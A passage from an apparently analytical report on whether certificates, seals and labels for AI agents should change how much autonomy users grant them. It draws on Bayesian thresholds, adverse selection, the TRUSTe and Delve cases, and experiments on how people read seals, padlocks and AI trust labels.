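If the time saved is worth £10 and a bad payment would cost £40, the threshold is 40/50, or 80 per cent. If a bad payment could cost £190, the threshold is 95 per cent. A mistaken reminder might cost about as much as the feature saves, which would put the threshold at 50 per cent. The same user can therefore be right to let an agent send reminders freely and still approve every payment by hand.

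*L* should include only losses that the user's approval would have prevented, which are few if the user approves requests without checking them. The rule also treats a £190 loss as 19 times as bad as a £10 gain is good, so a user who could not cover the rent after losing £190 should use a larger *L*. A spending limit that caps the loss at £40 lowers the threshold from 95 to 80 per cent, even if no one has learned more about the agent.

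### What a certificate adds

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 60 per cent of errands agents on the market are safe for payments. An issuer tests every one of them. It passes 90 per cent of the safe agents and, because its tests miss some faults, 30 per cent of the unsafe ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a certified agent is safe:

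P(safe | certified) = (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 82%

This is enough to drop approval when a bad payment would cost £40, but well short of the 95 per cent needed when it could cost £190. Reminders needed only 50 per cent, so the user could have let any agent on this market send them without approval. The certificate should change the decision only for tasks with a threshold between 60 and 82 per cent, where the possible loss is between 1.5 and 4.5 times the benefit.

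A stricter issuer would widen that range. For a certified agent to have a 95 per cent chance of being safe, an issuer that passes 90 per cent of safe agents could pass no more than about 7 per cent of unsafe ones. Readers cannot work out the share of unsafe agents an issuer passes from the number of tests in a vendor's announcement.

Two users can reason correctly from the same seal and still grant an agent different levels of autonomy, because they began with different estimates of how many agents are safe. A user who thinks that only 30 per cent of agents are safe should put the chance that a certified one is safe at 56 per cent and keep approving its payments manually.

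### When the wrong vendors apply

Vendors choose whether to apply for a certificate, though the discussion so far has assumed that they all do. A well-known vendor whose customers already trust it may not bother, while an unknown vendor with a poor agent may badly need a certificate to show on its website. Economists call it adverse selection when the parties keenest on a deal are worse than average in a way the other side cannot see, as when bad drivers want more car insurance than good ones.

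Suppose the issuer's tests are as good as before, but only 20 per cent of safe agents apply, compared with 80 per cent of unsafe ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 agents in each case.

| | Every agent applies | 20% of safe and 80% of unsafe agents apply |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 safe, 400 unsafe | 120 safe, 320 unsafe |
| Certified | 540 safe, 120 unsafe | 108 safe, 96 unsafe |
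| Chance that a certified agent is safe | 82% | 53% |
| Chance that an uncertified agent is safe | 18% | 62% |

In the second case, a certified agent has a 53 per cent chance of being safe, which is below the 60 per cent the user started with, so an agent with no certificate is more likely to be safe. This happens even though the issuer has not lied or relaxed its standard, and rejects more than half of applicants. With these applicants, it would have to pass fewer than 22.5 per cent of unsafe agents for its certificate to count in an agent's favour.

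### TRUSTe's seals

Website privacy seals produced a reversal of this kind in the 2000s. TRUSTe was the best-known issuer, and Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether sites with the TRUSTe seal were safer than sites without it. He reasoned, as in the example above, that a seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones.

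Visitors can't normally see which sites are trustworthy, so Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman matched the results for about half a million popular sites to TRUSTe's list of members.

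By SiteAdvisor's measure, 50 of the 924 sites with the seal were untrustworthy, or 5.4 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without it. About 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones, so seeing it should have cut a visitor's odds that the site was trustworthy by more than half. A visitor who needed to be 80 per cent sure that a site was trustworthy could still have used either kind. One who needed to be 95 per cent sure should have preferred a site without the seal, because only 94.6 per cent of certified sites were trustworthy.

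Direct Revenue was a certified member in January 2006. Its advertising software was known for getting onto computers without consent, and it reinstalled itself after users removed it, sometimes disguised as a printer driver.

Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or had email sign-up forms, because TRUSTe's members may have run more complicated websites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant. It also remained when he controlled for traffic and the type of web address.

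Edelman found a better record at BBBOnLine, a rival seal that required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory history of handling complaints. Of its 287 sites, 3 were untrustworthy, about 1 per cent. He concludes that this seal had some positive value, but with so few bad sites the advantage was not statistically significant, and his estimate for complex sites alone points in the opposite direction. The stricter review was also slow, and BBBOnLine later closed its privacy programme to new applicants.

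TRUSTe's membership seems to have got worse as it grew. None of the 28 sites on its list in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of 1,554 sites in January 2006. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed that sites that were bad when he studied them had always been bad. The trend fits his explanation of why a poor seal can survive. If people learn slowly, they keep judging the seal by its respectable early members, and later applicants benefit from that reputation. If everyone knew what the seal was worth, visitors would ignore it and sites would stop paying for it.

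TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when an early version of the study circulated. It replied that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification on average, and that every certified site had to change something first. Neither point refutes Edelman's conclusion, because the value of a certificate as evidence depends on who applies and which applicants pass. In the invented market above, the issuer rejects 54 per cent of applicants and its certificate is still evidence against the holder.

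TRUSTe could have made the stronger point that SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe mainly required sites to disclose what they did with personal data. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still comply with TRUSTe's rules. Edelman's study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to things visitors cared about, but does not establish that TRUSTe misapplied its own standard. Edelman also had no list of failed applicants, so he could not separate the effect of which sites applied from the effect of lax checks. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

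### Missed reviews

In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with TRUSTe. TRUSTe had said on its website that it recertified every holder of its privacy seals each year, but according to the FTC's complaint, it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process. The FTC (2015) made the order final after public comment.

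TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing. PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), a reposted press report, gives TRUSTe's defence that the missed reviews were less than 10 per cent of those scheduled and concerned clients with multi-year contracts. Most of these clients had two-year contracts, so TRUSTe reviewed them every other year.

The case was about the missed reviews, and the FTC did not claim that the sites had broken TRUSTe's rules. But a missed review can matter even if nobody has cheated, because what was certified can change, and AI agents probably change faster than privacy policies did. The agent in the earlier example was 82 per cent likely to be safe on the day it passed. If one safe agent in ten becomes unsafe within a year, perhaps because the vendor has switched to a different language model, and none of the unsafe ones improve, that figure falls to 74 per cent. A user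 who turned on payments at a threshold of 80 per cent should then turn them off, even though the seal looks the same.

### Delve and LiteLLM

In 2026 a dispute broke out over whether some certificates held by AI companies were based on proper audits. It centred on Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million that sells software to help companies prepare for security audits. Its customers mostly want two documents. One is a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses a company's internal controls over matters such as security and privacy. The other is a certificate for ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, both are about the organisation, not the agent.

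In March, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the start-up Delve produced fake evidence and wrote conclusions that audit firms rubber-stamped. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes the anonymous author as a former client and reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory.

Delve denied the claims. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that it has never issued compliance reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and sign the final reports, and that what the author called fake evidence was a set of templates for customers to complete. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, blamed a "coordinated, targeted cyberattack" and a smear campaign. He also apologised to customers and conceded that Delve had grown quickly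 and fallen short of its own standard. He announced free repeat audits, the removal of some audit firms from Delve's network, and a halt to any automation that touched the auditors' work. These changes suggest that Delve saw weaknesses in its process, but they are not an admission of fraud, and none of these accounts reports a finding by a court or regulator.

One of Delve's customers was LiteLLM, an open-source tool that developers use to connect their software to language models. TechInformed reports that LiteLLM's website advertised both SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification, and Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* says both came through Delve. During the dispute, attackers published versions of LiteLLM that contained malware for stealing passwords and other login details. Trend Micro, citing an analysis by FutureSearch, reports that the attackers had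 hijacked the project maintainers' accounts.

The breach alone is weak evidence about the audit and no evidence that Delve faked anything. Attackers can also hijack accounts at a company that has passed a careful audit, since an audit is meant to make such incidents less likely and cannot rule them out. LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, nevertheless announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would recertify with Vanta, another compliance company, and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM has since published an updated SOC 2 report.

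A user can respond to an allegation like this without settling who is right. Suppose the errands user thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the issuer passes everyone, and otherwise believes it passes 90 per cent of safe agents and 30 per cent of unsafe ones. Averaged over the two possibilities, the pass rates are 92 and 44 per cent. If every agent applies, the probability that a certified one is safe falls from 82 to 76 per cent. Even this modest suspicion takes it below the 80 per cent threshold, so the user should go back to approving payments. Some checks can reduce the suspicion. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends asking who carried out the audit and whether they had a conflict of interest. It adds that reports of "zero incidents" across hundreds of organisations should make a buyer curious.

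### An experimental market for lemons

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how closely people come to doing what they ought to do, as described above. Their experiment takes its name from a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof on used cars, some of which are "lemons" with defects that a buyer can't see. The AI systems were simulated decision aids, not agents, but participants had to either hand over a decision or make it themselves, so the experiment measured reliance directly.

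The researchers recruited 330 people online and asked each to make 30 decisions. Ten were about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, participants could answer for themselves or pick one of ten AI systems to answer for them. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 US cents, and a wrong one earned nothing. After each decision, participants learned whether the answer was right and then saw a new set of ten systems.

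Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and lemons 15 per cent. (One passage in the paper gives 15 per cent as the lemons' error rate, but the payoff calculations use it as their accuracy, and participants' earnings fit that reading.) Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group, and participants were not told how many.

The groups also differed in what they could find out about each system. With no disclosure, they saw only its name. With partial disclosure, they saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for one lemon in three. A low score therefore always meant a lemon, while a high score only made a system more likely to be good. The score works much like the invented certificate, whose issuer passes every safe agent and a third of the unsafe ones. A final group of 30 people, facing nine lemons, got full disclosure, which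 added a score for the quality of each system's training data. That score identified the one good system with certainty.

The researchers compared people's choices with those of an ideal decision-maker who updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected earnings. Their condition for using an AI system is equivalent to the delegation threshold. Based on earlier studies, they assumed that people working alone would be right 55 per cent of the time, earning an average of 16.5 coins per decision. A good system would earn 27 coins and a lemon 4.5. Delegating to a good system therefore gains 10.5 coins and delegating to a lemon loses 12, which gives a threshold of 12/22.5, or 53 per cent. The table compares the ideal decision-maker's choices with what people did. It combines the groups with no disclosure and partial disclosure because their delegation rates did not differ significantly.

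| Lemons among ten systems | Chance that a random system is good | Chance that a system with a high score is good | Model's advice | Decisions people delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 88% | Always delegate | 60% |
| 6 | 40% | 67% | Delegate only with scores | 48% |
| 9 | 10% | 25% | Never delegate | 33% |

People rightly delegated less as lemons became more common, but they didn't adjust nearly enough. When three of the ten systems were lemons, they made two-fifths of the decisions themselves, although delegating would have earned the average person more. When nine were lemons, they still delegated a third of the decisions, even though a system with a high score was probably a lemon. Feedback helped only a little. Erlei and colleagues repeatedly asked participants how many systems were lemons. Their guesses were too high when there were three and too low when there were six or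 nine, and they did not improve significantly over time.

Partial disclosure barely changed how much people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. It cut the odds that a delegated decision went to a lemon by about 90 per cent with three lemons, 60 per cent with six and 55 per cent with nine. Over ten decisions with three lemons, people who had accuracy scores earned 36 more coins than those who didn't, or about one extra correct answer. With six lemons they earned 24 more, nearly offsetting the harm from doubling the number of lemons. With nine, they earned 8 more, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

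The accuracy scores did not help people judge *whether* to delegate. With six lemons, the best choice under the model switches from never delegating to always delegating once scores are available, but people delegated about as often with or without them. The scores also did not make people who were worse at a task more likely to delegate it, or people who were better at it more likely to keep it. If certificates for agents work the same way, they may help users choose between two agents but do little to help them set the right level of autonomy for either.

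Full disclosure helped most. Participants who had it earned about 91 more coins per ten decisions than those who faced nine lemons with no information. But they still delegated only 58 per cent of the time, even though they could tell that the system was right nine times in ten. The researchers estimate that they lost 147 coins on average as a result, about a fifth of what they would have earned by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, preferred to stay in control, or distrusted the AI despite the figures, but the experiment could not separate these explanations.

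The setting favoured labels more than a real market does. Every score was honest and the chance that a lemon had a high score was fixed, so adverse selection could not arise among sellers seeking the label. The lemons were also unusually bad. They were right 15 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would be right half the time, so they should be easier to notice than a real agent that fails on one payment in fifty. A wrong answer forfeited only a few cents, much less than someone who uses an agent for errands could lose by letting the wrong one pay the bills.

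## What users understand by seals, certificates and proofs

The accuracy scores in Erlei and colleagues' experiment had a clear meaning, but someone who sees a "certified" mark on an agent's set-up screen has to guess what the issuer checked, and may guess wrong. The expectation gap is the difference between what an assurance claim covers and what users think it covers. The term comes from accounting, where many people expect an auditor to find any fraud in a company, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no serious misstatement.

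A user who misunderstands what a certificate covers can lose money even if the issuer has been honest. Suppose the issuer of the errands agent's certificate checked only how the vendor stores data, which has no bearing on whether payments go to the right person. If 60 per cent of agents on the market are safe for payments, the chance that this one is safe is still 60 per cent. A user who thinks the issuer tested payments might put it at 82 per cent, as in the earlier example. With £10 to gain if the agent is safe and £40 to lose if it isn't, that user expects an average gain of just under £1 from turning payments on, but the actual average is a loss of £10.

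Four misreadings matter most for agents.

| What the claim covers | What the user takes it to mean | On the errands agent |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's process | The results will be good | The vendor manages its risks properly, so the agent will pay the right plumber. |
| Identity | Good behaviour | The agent has a verified operator, so it will ignore instructions hidden in a web page. |
| One proven property | General safety | The agent can't spend more than £200 a month, so it will spend the £200 sensibly. |
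| A past check | The present state | The agent passed in the spring, so the version running today would pass too. |

*AI Certification* (2021), an assessment of early certification programmes for AI, uses two terms that help describe how users misread process certificates. "Symbol-substance coupling" is the link between a certificate and what its holder does, and "means-ends coupling" is the link between those practices and the programme's aim. A user who expects good results from a process certificate is assuming that means-ends coupling is tight.

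Issuers could also narrow this gap by checking more. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps*, an international working group wants joint certificates that cover both an organisation's management system and its product.

### Web seals

Most of the evidence on what people understand by seals, certificates and proofs comes from websites. In 1997 the American and Canadian accountancy institutes launched WebTrust, a seal for online shops. An accountant checked that the shop disclosed its business practices, processed orders and bills correctly, and protected customers' information, but did not check the goods. *Consumer Perceptions of CPA WebTrust Assurances* (Houston and Taylor, 1999) found that consumers nevertheless took the seal as some assurance of product quality.

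Kirlappos, Sasse and Harvey (2012), in *Why Trust Seals Don't Work*, asked 60 experienced online shoppers to rate six websites, with and without seals, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The eye tracker showed that 38 per cent of the shoppers noticed none of the seals. Those who noticed a seal rated the site as more trustworthy than the same site without one, but interviews showed that many of them misunderstood what seals mean. Some believed that a seal made any website legitimate. The researchers concluded that seals gave shoppers little protection from scams, and suggested that software should verify a site's authenticity automatically.

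People also overlook notices about AI. Hedrih's *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* reports on a German experiment in which some participants read a nutrition text with a note that ChatGPT had written it. Afterwards, 59 per cent of them said that the text had named no source. The note disclosed authorship and gave no assurance, so the figure doesn't measure how people interpret a certificate, but it suggests that many won't notice a small one. A vendor can fix this by making the seal bigger, but if most people who notice a seal read too much into it, a bigger one will mislead more people.

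### The padlock

For years web browsers showed a padlock beside a site's address when the connection was encrypted. To set up an encrypted connection, a site needs a certificate in which an issuer confirms that whoever runs the site controls its domain name. The encryption prevents anyone between the user and the site from reading a password or card number. A thief who registers a name resembling a bank's does control that name, and can get a valid certificate for it for free. The connection to the thief's site is then encrypted, but the thief still receives any password the victim enters.

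Google researchers Felt, Reeder, Ainslie and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, surveyed 1,329 people about the symbols in Chrome, then tested 40 icons and seven short phrases on thousands more. Chrome adopted the three indicators they proposed and kept the padlock for secure connections, but people continued to misread the padlock. In *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), Google reported that only 11 per cent of participants in its 2021 research correctly understood the padlock's precise meaning.

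Some of the other 89 per cent may have known roughly that the padlock has to do with encryption without knowing its precise meaning. The dangerous mistake is to think it means the site is honest. By 2023 nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used encrypted connections and so displayed the padlock. The FBI had already warned people not to trust a site because of it. Google gave up on explaining the symbol and in September 2023 replaced it in Chrome with two sliders, the usual icon for settings.

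A stricter kind of web certificate had a related weakness. Issuers checked that the site belonged to a registered company, and browsers displayed the company's name next to the address. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and got one of these certificates for his own website. The well-known payments company Stripe is registered in Delaware. The issuer made no error, because Carroll's company existed and had that name, but most visitors would have taken it for the payments company. A user who sees that an agent's operator is verified could make the same mistake.

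### Verified accounts

Two experiments on Twitter's blue tick found little evidence that people confuse verified identity with good behaviour. At the time, Twitter gave the tick to accounts of public interest after confirming who owned them, without checking anything the owners wrote. *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (Vaidya, Votipka, Mazurek and colleagues, 2019) reports a study run twice, a year apart, with 748 and 2,041 participants, who saw tweets from unfamiliar accounts with or without the tick. The tick had no significant effect on whether people were willing to share a tweet or act on it, and the researchers concluded that most users could distinguish an authentic account from a credible message.

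This is good evidence that the expectation gap isn't inevitable. But it may not apply to agents, because participants could judge the tweet's content for themselves. A user setting up an agent has no messages or payments to judge yet, so they may rely more on the mark. The participants also had little to lose.

Twitter's blue tick later changed meaning while looking much the same. In November 2022 Twitter began selling it to anyone who paid $8 a month. Someone bought one for a fake account in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. People who had correctly learned what the tick used to mean now misread it. Users who learn what an AI certificate covers could likewise misread it if the issuer later rewrites the standard.

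### What people expect from differential privacy

Researchers know more about how people understand mathematical guarantees of privacy than about how they understand proofs of safety. Differential privacy is a guarantee that the result of an analysis will be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data is included. The formal condition is

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

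where *D* and *D*′ are any two datasets that differ in one person's data, *M* is the procedure that produces the result, and *S* is any set of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At zero, the result reveals nothing about any individual, and the protection weakens as ε grows.

A survey about missed rent payments shows how this works. Each tenant secretly flips a coin. On heads, the tenant answers truthfully. On tails, the tenant flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A tenant who has missed a payment has a 75 per cent chance of saying "yes", and one who hasn't has a 25 per cent chance. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If a landlord thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a tenant had missed a payment, a "yes" should raise it to 25 per cent, so the answer reveals something even though the tenant has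 real protection.

In this version, called local differential privacy, tenants disguise their answers before anyone collects them. In the central version, an organisation collects the true answers and adds random noise only to the statistics it publishes. Both versions can satisfy the formula, but a hacker who breaks into the organisation's database finds disguised answers in the local version and true ones in the central version. A person who hears only that a company "uses differential privacy" can't tell whether a hacker could get their true answers this way.

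In *"I need a better description"*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) ran a series of surveys with 2,424 people about their expectations of differential privacy. Participants cared about the kinds of leak that it can prevent and were more willing to share information when such leaks were less likely. The researchers also collected descriptions of differential privacy that people might meet in practice and tested what participants concluded from them. These descriptions set expectations "haphazardly". Different wordings led people to expect protection from different leaks, and whether they were right depended on how the organisation had set up its system.

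This doesn't give a single error rate, because the same belief can be true of one system and false of another. For example, "A hacker could not learn my medical history" is reasonable to believe about a local system with a small ε but false of a central system with poor security. A description can therefore mislead people even if every sentence in it is true.

Explanations can help if they focus on consequences. In four online experiments about a health app, Xiong, Wang, Li and Jha (*Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication*, 2020) found that people understood more when a description of differential privacy explained its implications rather than its definition or workings. Nanayakkara, Smart, Cummings and colleagues (*What Are the Chances?*, 2023) tested ways to explain ε with 963 people. Two explanations gave the odds that someone would draw a conclusion about the reader if the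 reader shared their data and if they didn't. A third showed examples of the system's output. The odds worked better than the examples, and better than an existing style of explanation that left ε out.

*Models Matter* (Smart, Nanayakkara, Cummings and colleagues, 2024) examined the difference between local and central systems and found that explaining the process alone did not give people accurate expectations. A nutrition-style label that set out what the guarantee meant for different risks was more promising. Adding a short explanation of how the technique works to that label increased trust.

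One important similarity to formal verification is that experts prove a statement about a precisely defined property, under assumptions, while users get a sentence or two instead of the formula. Those sentences can leave out the most important assumption, such as who holds the true data or whether every payment passes through the verified program.

The comparison with differential privacy holds less well for the property being proved. Differential privacy is hard to picture because it limits what others can infer, and does so by degree. A monthly spending cap is simple, and most people would probably understand "this agent can't spend more than £200 a month" without help. They might still think the proof makes the agent's purchases sensible. The research on differential privacy gives no estimate of how many would, because the participants were deciding whether to give up data, not whether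 to let software act for them.

In research on AI seals, participants wanted verification most, although they understood verification seals less well than any other kind. Participants in the robo-advisor experiment by Tausch and colleagues reported feeling that they understood, but such a feeling doesn't show that a person could say what a proof leaves out.

### How experts and lay users see AI certificates

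The documents that would correct a misreading of a label are usually hard to understand. Scharowski (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, points out that the material auditors use is written for regulators and experts. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), a marketing paper on certification labels, notes that many end-users lack the expertise to understand audit results. Those users have to rely on the label and whatever they have heard about it.

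The German inspection bodies known as TÜV, familiar to drivers from roadworthiness tests, are piloting a certificate for AI applications, according to t3n's *TÜV-geprüfte KI* (2026). The article's introduction says the programme should soon help with the questions of whether it is safe to give an AI sensitive data and whether its answers are really right. heise online's *Soll Vertrauen stärken* (2026) used the same words to promote the story on social media. The programme may well test accuracy, but no certificate can establish that the answer on a user's screen is right. Readers of the announcement could come to expect that assurance before the first certificate has been issued to the public.

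At CHI 2026, a leading conference on how people use computers, researchers presented interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users about certification. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary of the study on a consultancy's website, reports that lay users saw certification as a clear cue to trust a system, while the experts were more sceptical and their trust depended on how rigorous the certification process was.

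The two groups also disagreed about when a certified system should be checked again. Experts wanted a new check whenever the system changed, while lay users preferred one every year. An annual check suits a car, which changes slowly through wear, but a vendor that updates its agent every month would release eleven uncertified versions between checks. The lay users' preference suggests that many people would be comfortable with a certificate several versions out of date. It doesn't prove that they would mistake a past check for a current one, since the lay users recognised that AI systems need continued monitoring.

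Both the experts and the lay users preferred independent organisations as issuers, and they also thought well of government agencies. Only one lay user favoured private companies, and the experts worried that such companies would have conflicts of interest. A private company issues AIUC-1, so a user who assumes that every AI seal comes from a public or non-profit body would be wrong.

To prevent fraud, the experts favored technical methods such as cryptography more, while the lay users favored strict laws and penalties. Both groups wanted more demanding certification for high-risk systems, with tests in real conditions. For medical uses, experts thought an issuer should assess the doctor and the AI together. That scope makes sense because a system that does well with an attentive doctor may do badly with one who approves everything. OwnYourAI presents the findings next to advertising for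 its own certification services. The study had 30 interviewees, so it can show what kinds of view exist but not how common they are.

### A label that confused practitioners

In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues interviewed 16 people interested in AI, nearly all of whom had used or built it. They showed them two prototype labels that looked like the energy labels on European washing machines. Each label gave an image-recognition model an overall letter grade and figures for accuracy, running time, power use and robustness (how well the model copes with altered images).

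The overall grade could mislead someone who cared mainly about correct answers. MobileNetV3Small got an A although it was right on only 63 per cent of the images in a standard test, while EfficientNetB4 was right on 81 per cent and got a C. The grade combined all four measures, and MobileNetV3Small, the smaller model, used much less power and ran faster. One interviewee, a software developer who rated himself an expert, asked how much weight accuracy and power had in the grade. Users can change the weights in the labelling software, but someone who sees only the printed label cannot tell how much each measure counts.

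One interviewee also misunderstood "robustness", which he thought meant that the model "hallucinates very little". Hallucination is when a language model makes things up, but these models only sort images into categories. He had used AI at work and applied "robustness" to the problem he knew. Some interviewees noticed that the icons had different colours only after they saw the second label. People setting up an agent at home will probably do no better than these practitioners, who misread labels even while two researchers were asking about them.

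The interviewees still liked the labels, mostly because they were quick to use. They mentioned benefits for decisions more than 50 times, and one said the label saved him a lot of time. They also wanted more detail. Non-experts found the figures too technical, while experts also wanted to see papers and benchmarks and run their own tests. Several suggested a second page of explanations or an interactive version in which users choose what to see. This would help people who want more information, but not those who look only at the letter.

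Many interviewees wanted a central, official or independent authority to issue the labels, but they struggled to name one. Nearly half worried about bias or abuse, such as someone bribing the issuer or gaming the label. One said this had happened with organic food. Some preferred an open method that anyone could use to check the results, and one proposed that users certify AI democratically. Another thought how well a system worked mattered more than who had published the label.

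The labels also changed what people talked about. Interviewees hardly mentioned energy use when they described what they needed from AI, but discussed it at length once they saw it on the label. Fischer and colleagues see this as a useful nudge towards sustainable choices. But if a label for agents gave prominent scores for privacy and security and none for mistaken payments, users could easily forget about that risk.

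The sample was probably biased in favour of labels, because the researchers recruited through social media and mailing lists, five interviewees were former colleagues of at least one of them, and two of the researchers had developed the labelling software. This makes the praise less convincing, but it doesn't account for the misunderstandings, which the researchers had no reason to encourage.

### Traffic-light labels

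When a product either has a certificate or doesn't, people have to guess about the products without one. The psychologist Christina Pfeuffer tested labels with three levels as an alternative in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2025). In the study, 102 people rated their trust in imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with one that showed low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. Some labels used a traffic light and others used text.

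As the level on the label rose, trust and willingness to pay for the product rose, and anxiety fell. Participants also responded to the label's format. Text labels produced more trust and less anxiety than traffic lights that showed the same level, while traffic lights made people willing to pay more for an improvement.

In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people pictures of products with invented brand logos, a traffic-light label for overall trustworthiness and, in some cases, an advertising line. She told them that the label reflected seven criteria from the European Commission. A green light led to more trust than a yellow one, and a yellow one to more than a red one. Acceptance of the products and the intention to use them followed the same pattern. The advertising made no difference, and the labels did not change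 opinions of the brands.

In both experiments, people understood whether a label indicated higher or lower trustworthiness. Pfeuffer writes that such labels help people calibrate their judgements, but she did not measure whether the judgements became more accurate. The products didn't exist, so they had no actual trustworthiness to compare with the ratings. In the second experiment, she also assigned the lights at random and deliberately gave no thresholds for the levels or rule for combining the seven criteria.

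Participants in Pfeuffer's experiments rated products without a label about the same as products with an intermediate label. Pfeuffer calls this a bias and argues for mandatory labels. But a middling rating may have been a sensible guess in these experiments, because each label level appeared equally often and someone who knows nothing else about a product might reasonably expect it to be about average.

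In a real market, the right guess about an unlabeled product depends on which vendors apply for the label. If every vendor with a good product gets a green label, unlabeled products are worse than average, and people who rate them as intermediate trust them too much. If mostly poor vendors apply, as in the earlier example of adverse selection, unlabeled products may be better than average. A mandatory label would remove this uncertainty, but only if its levels reflected real differences between products.

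In the second experiment, participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly reacted more strongly to the labels, rating green-light products higher and red-light products lower than other participants did. Pfeuffer suggests that people may need some knowledge of AI to benefit from a label. A stronger reaction is an improvement only if the label is right, however. Pfeuffer also warns that some ratings may already have been too low to fall much further, which could have produced part of the pattern.

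### Claims about agents

None of these researchers tested what people think a certificate or proof about an AI agent covers. Pfeuffer came closest, with a smart fridge that she told participants could order groceries using the owner's credit card details. But participants only looked at pictures and rated their trust. She did not ask them what the label covered or whether they would let the fridge buy anything without the owner's approval.

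A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show several groups of people the set-up screen of an errands agent, with each group seeing a certificate, a verified operator, a proven spending cap or no claim. They could then ask whether statements such as "an outside body has tested the version I am installing" or "the agent will not pay the wrong person" were true. The group shown no claim would be essential as a baseline. If 40 per cent of people who see a certificate believe that the agent won't pay the wrong person, and 35 per cent believe it without one, the certificate accounts for only 5 percentage points, and the other 35 reflect an expectation that the software would work anyway.

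## How seals and certificates affect trust before use

People who misread a seal may still trust a system more because of it. Researchers have tested whether seals raise trust by describing a system, with or without a seal, to people who have never used it and asking how much they trust it. Some found that the seal raised trust considerably, and others found no effect. None of these experiments involved an AI agent. The newer ones mostly described AI that screens job applicants or recommends music, and the older ones used websites.

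### Before and after a Swiss label

Scharowski and four colleagues used a real label, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. Auditors check a digital service against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. The label then lasts three years, with two audits in that time.

The researchers surveyed a sample of 302 people in Switzerland that matched the census by age and gender. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), then rated their trust in each and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100. They then read about the label, answered questions about it, and rated the same two systems again, this time assuming both had the label.

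| Average rating | Without label | With label | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes: trust | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| High stakes: willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Low stakes: trust | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Low stakes: willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 |

All four rises were statistically significant. The researchers report effect sizes of 0.27 to 0.51, which divide the average rise by the standard deviation of individual people's rises. Dividing by the standard deviation of the original ratings, which is closer to how researchers compare separate groups, gives only about 0.2 to 0.3.

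When asked directly, 81 per cent of participants said they would prefer an AI system that had the label, but only 55 per cent thought the label addressed their concerns about AI. Interviews with 12 other people suggest why. Most of their worries were about data, which the label covers, but the label gave no figure for how often a system was right. One interviewee wanted to know whether that was 99 per cent of the time or 80, and some warned that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust". Interviewees also wanted full documentation and the auditors' reasons for approving the use of AI for a given purpose at all. Eleven of the 12 indicated that the security criterion covered what they had in mind, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction".

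The foundation that owns the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey sample. The researchers state that they designed and analysed the study independently.

### Three experiments with separate groups

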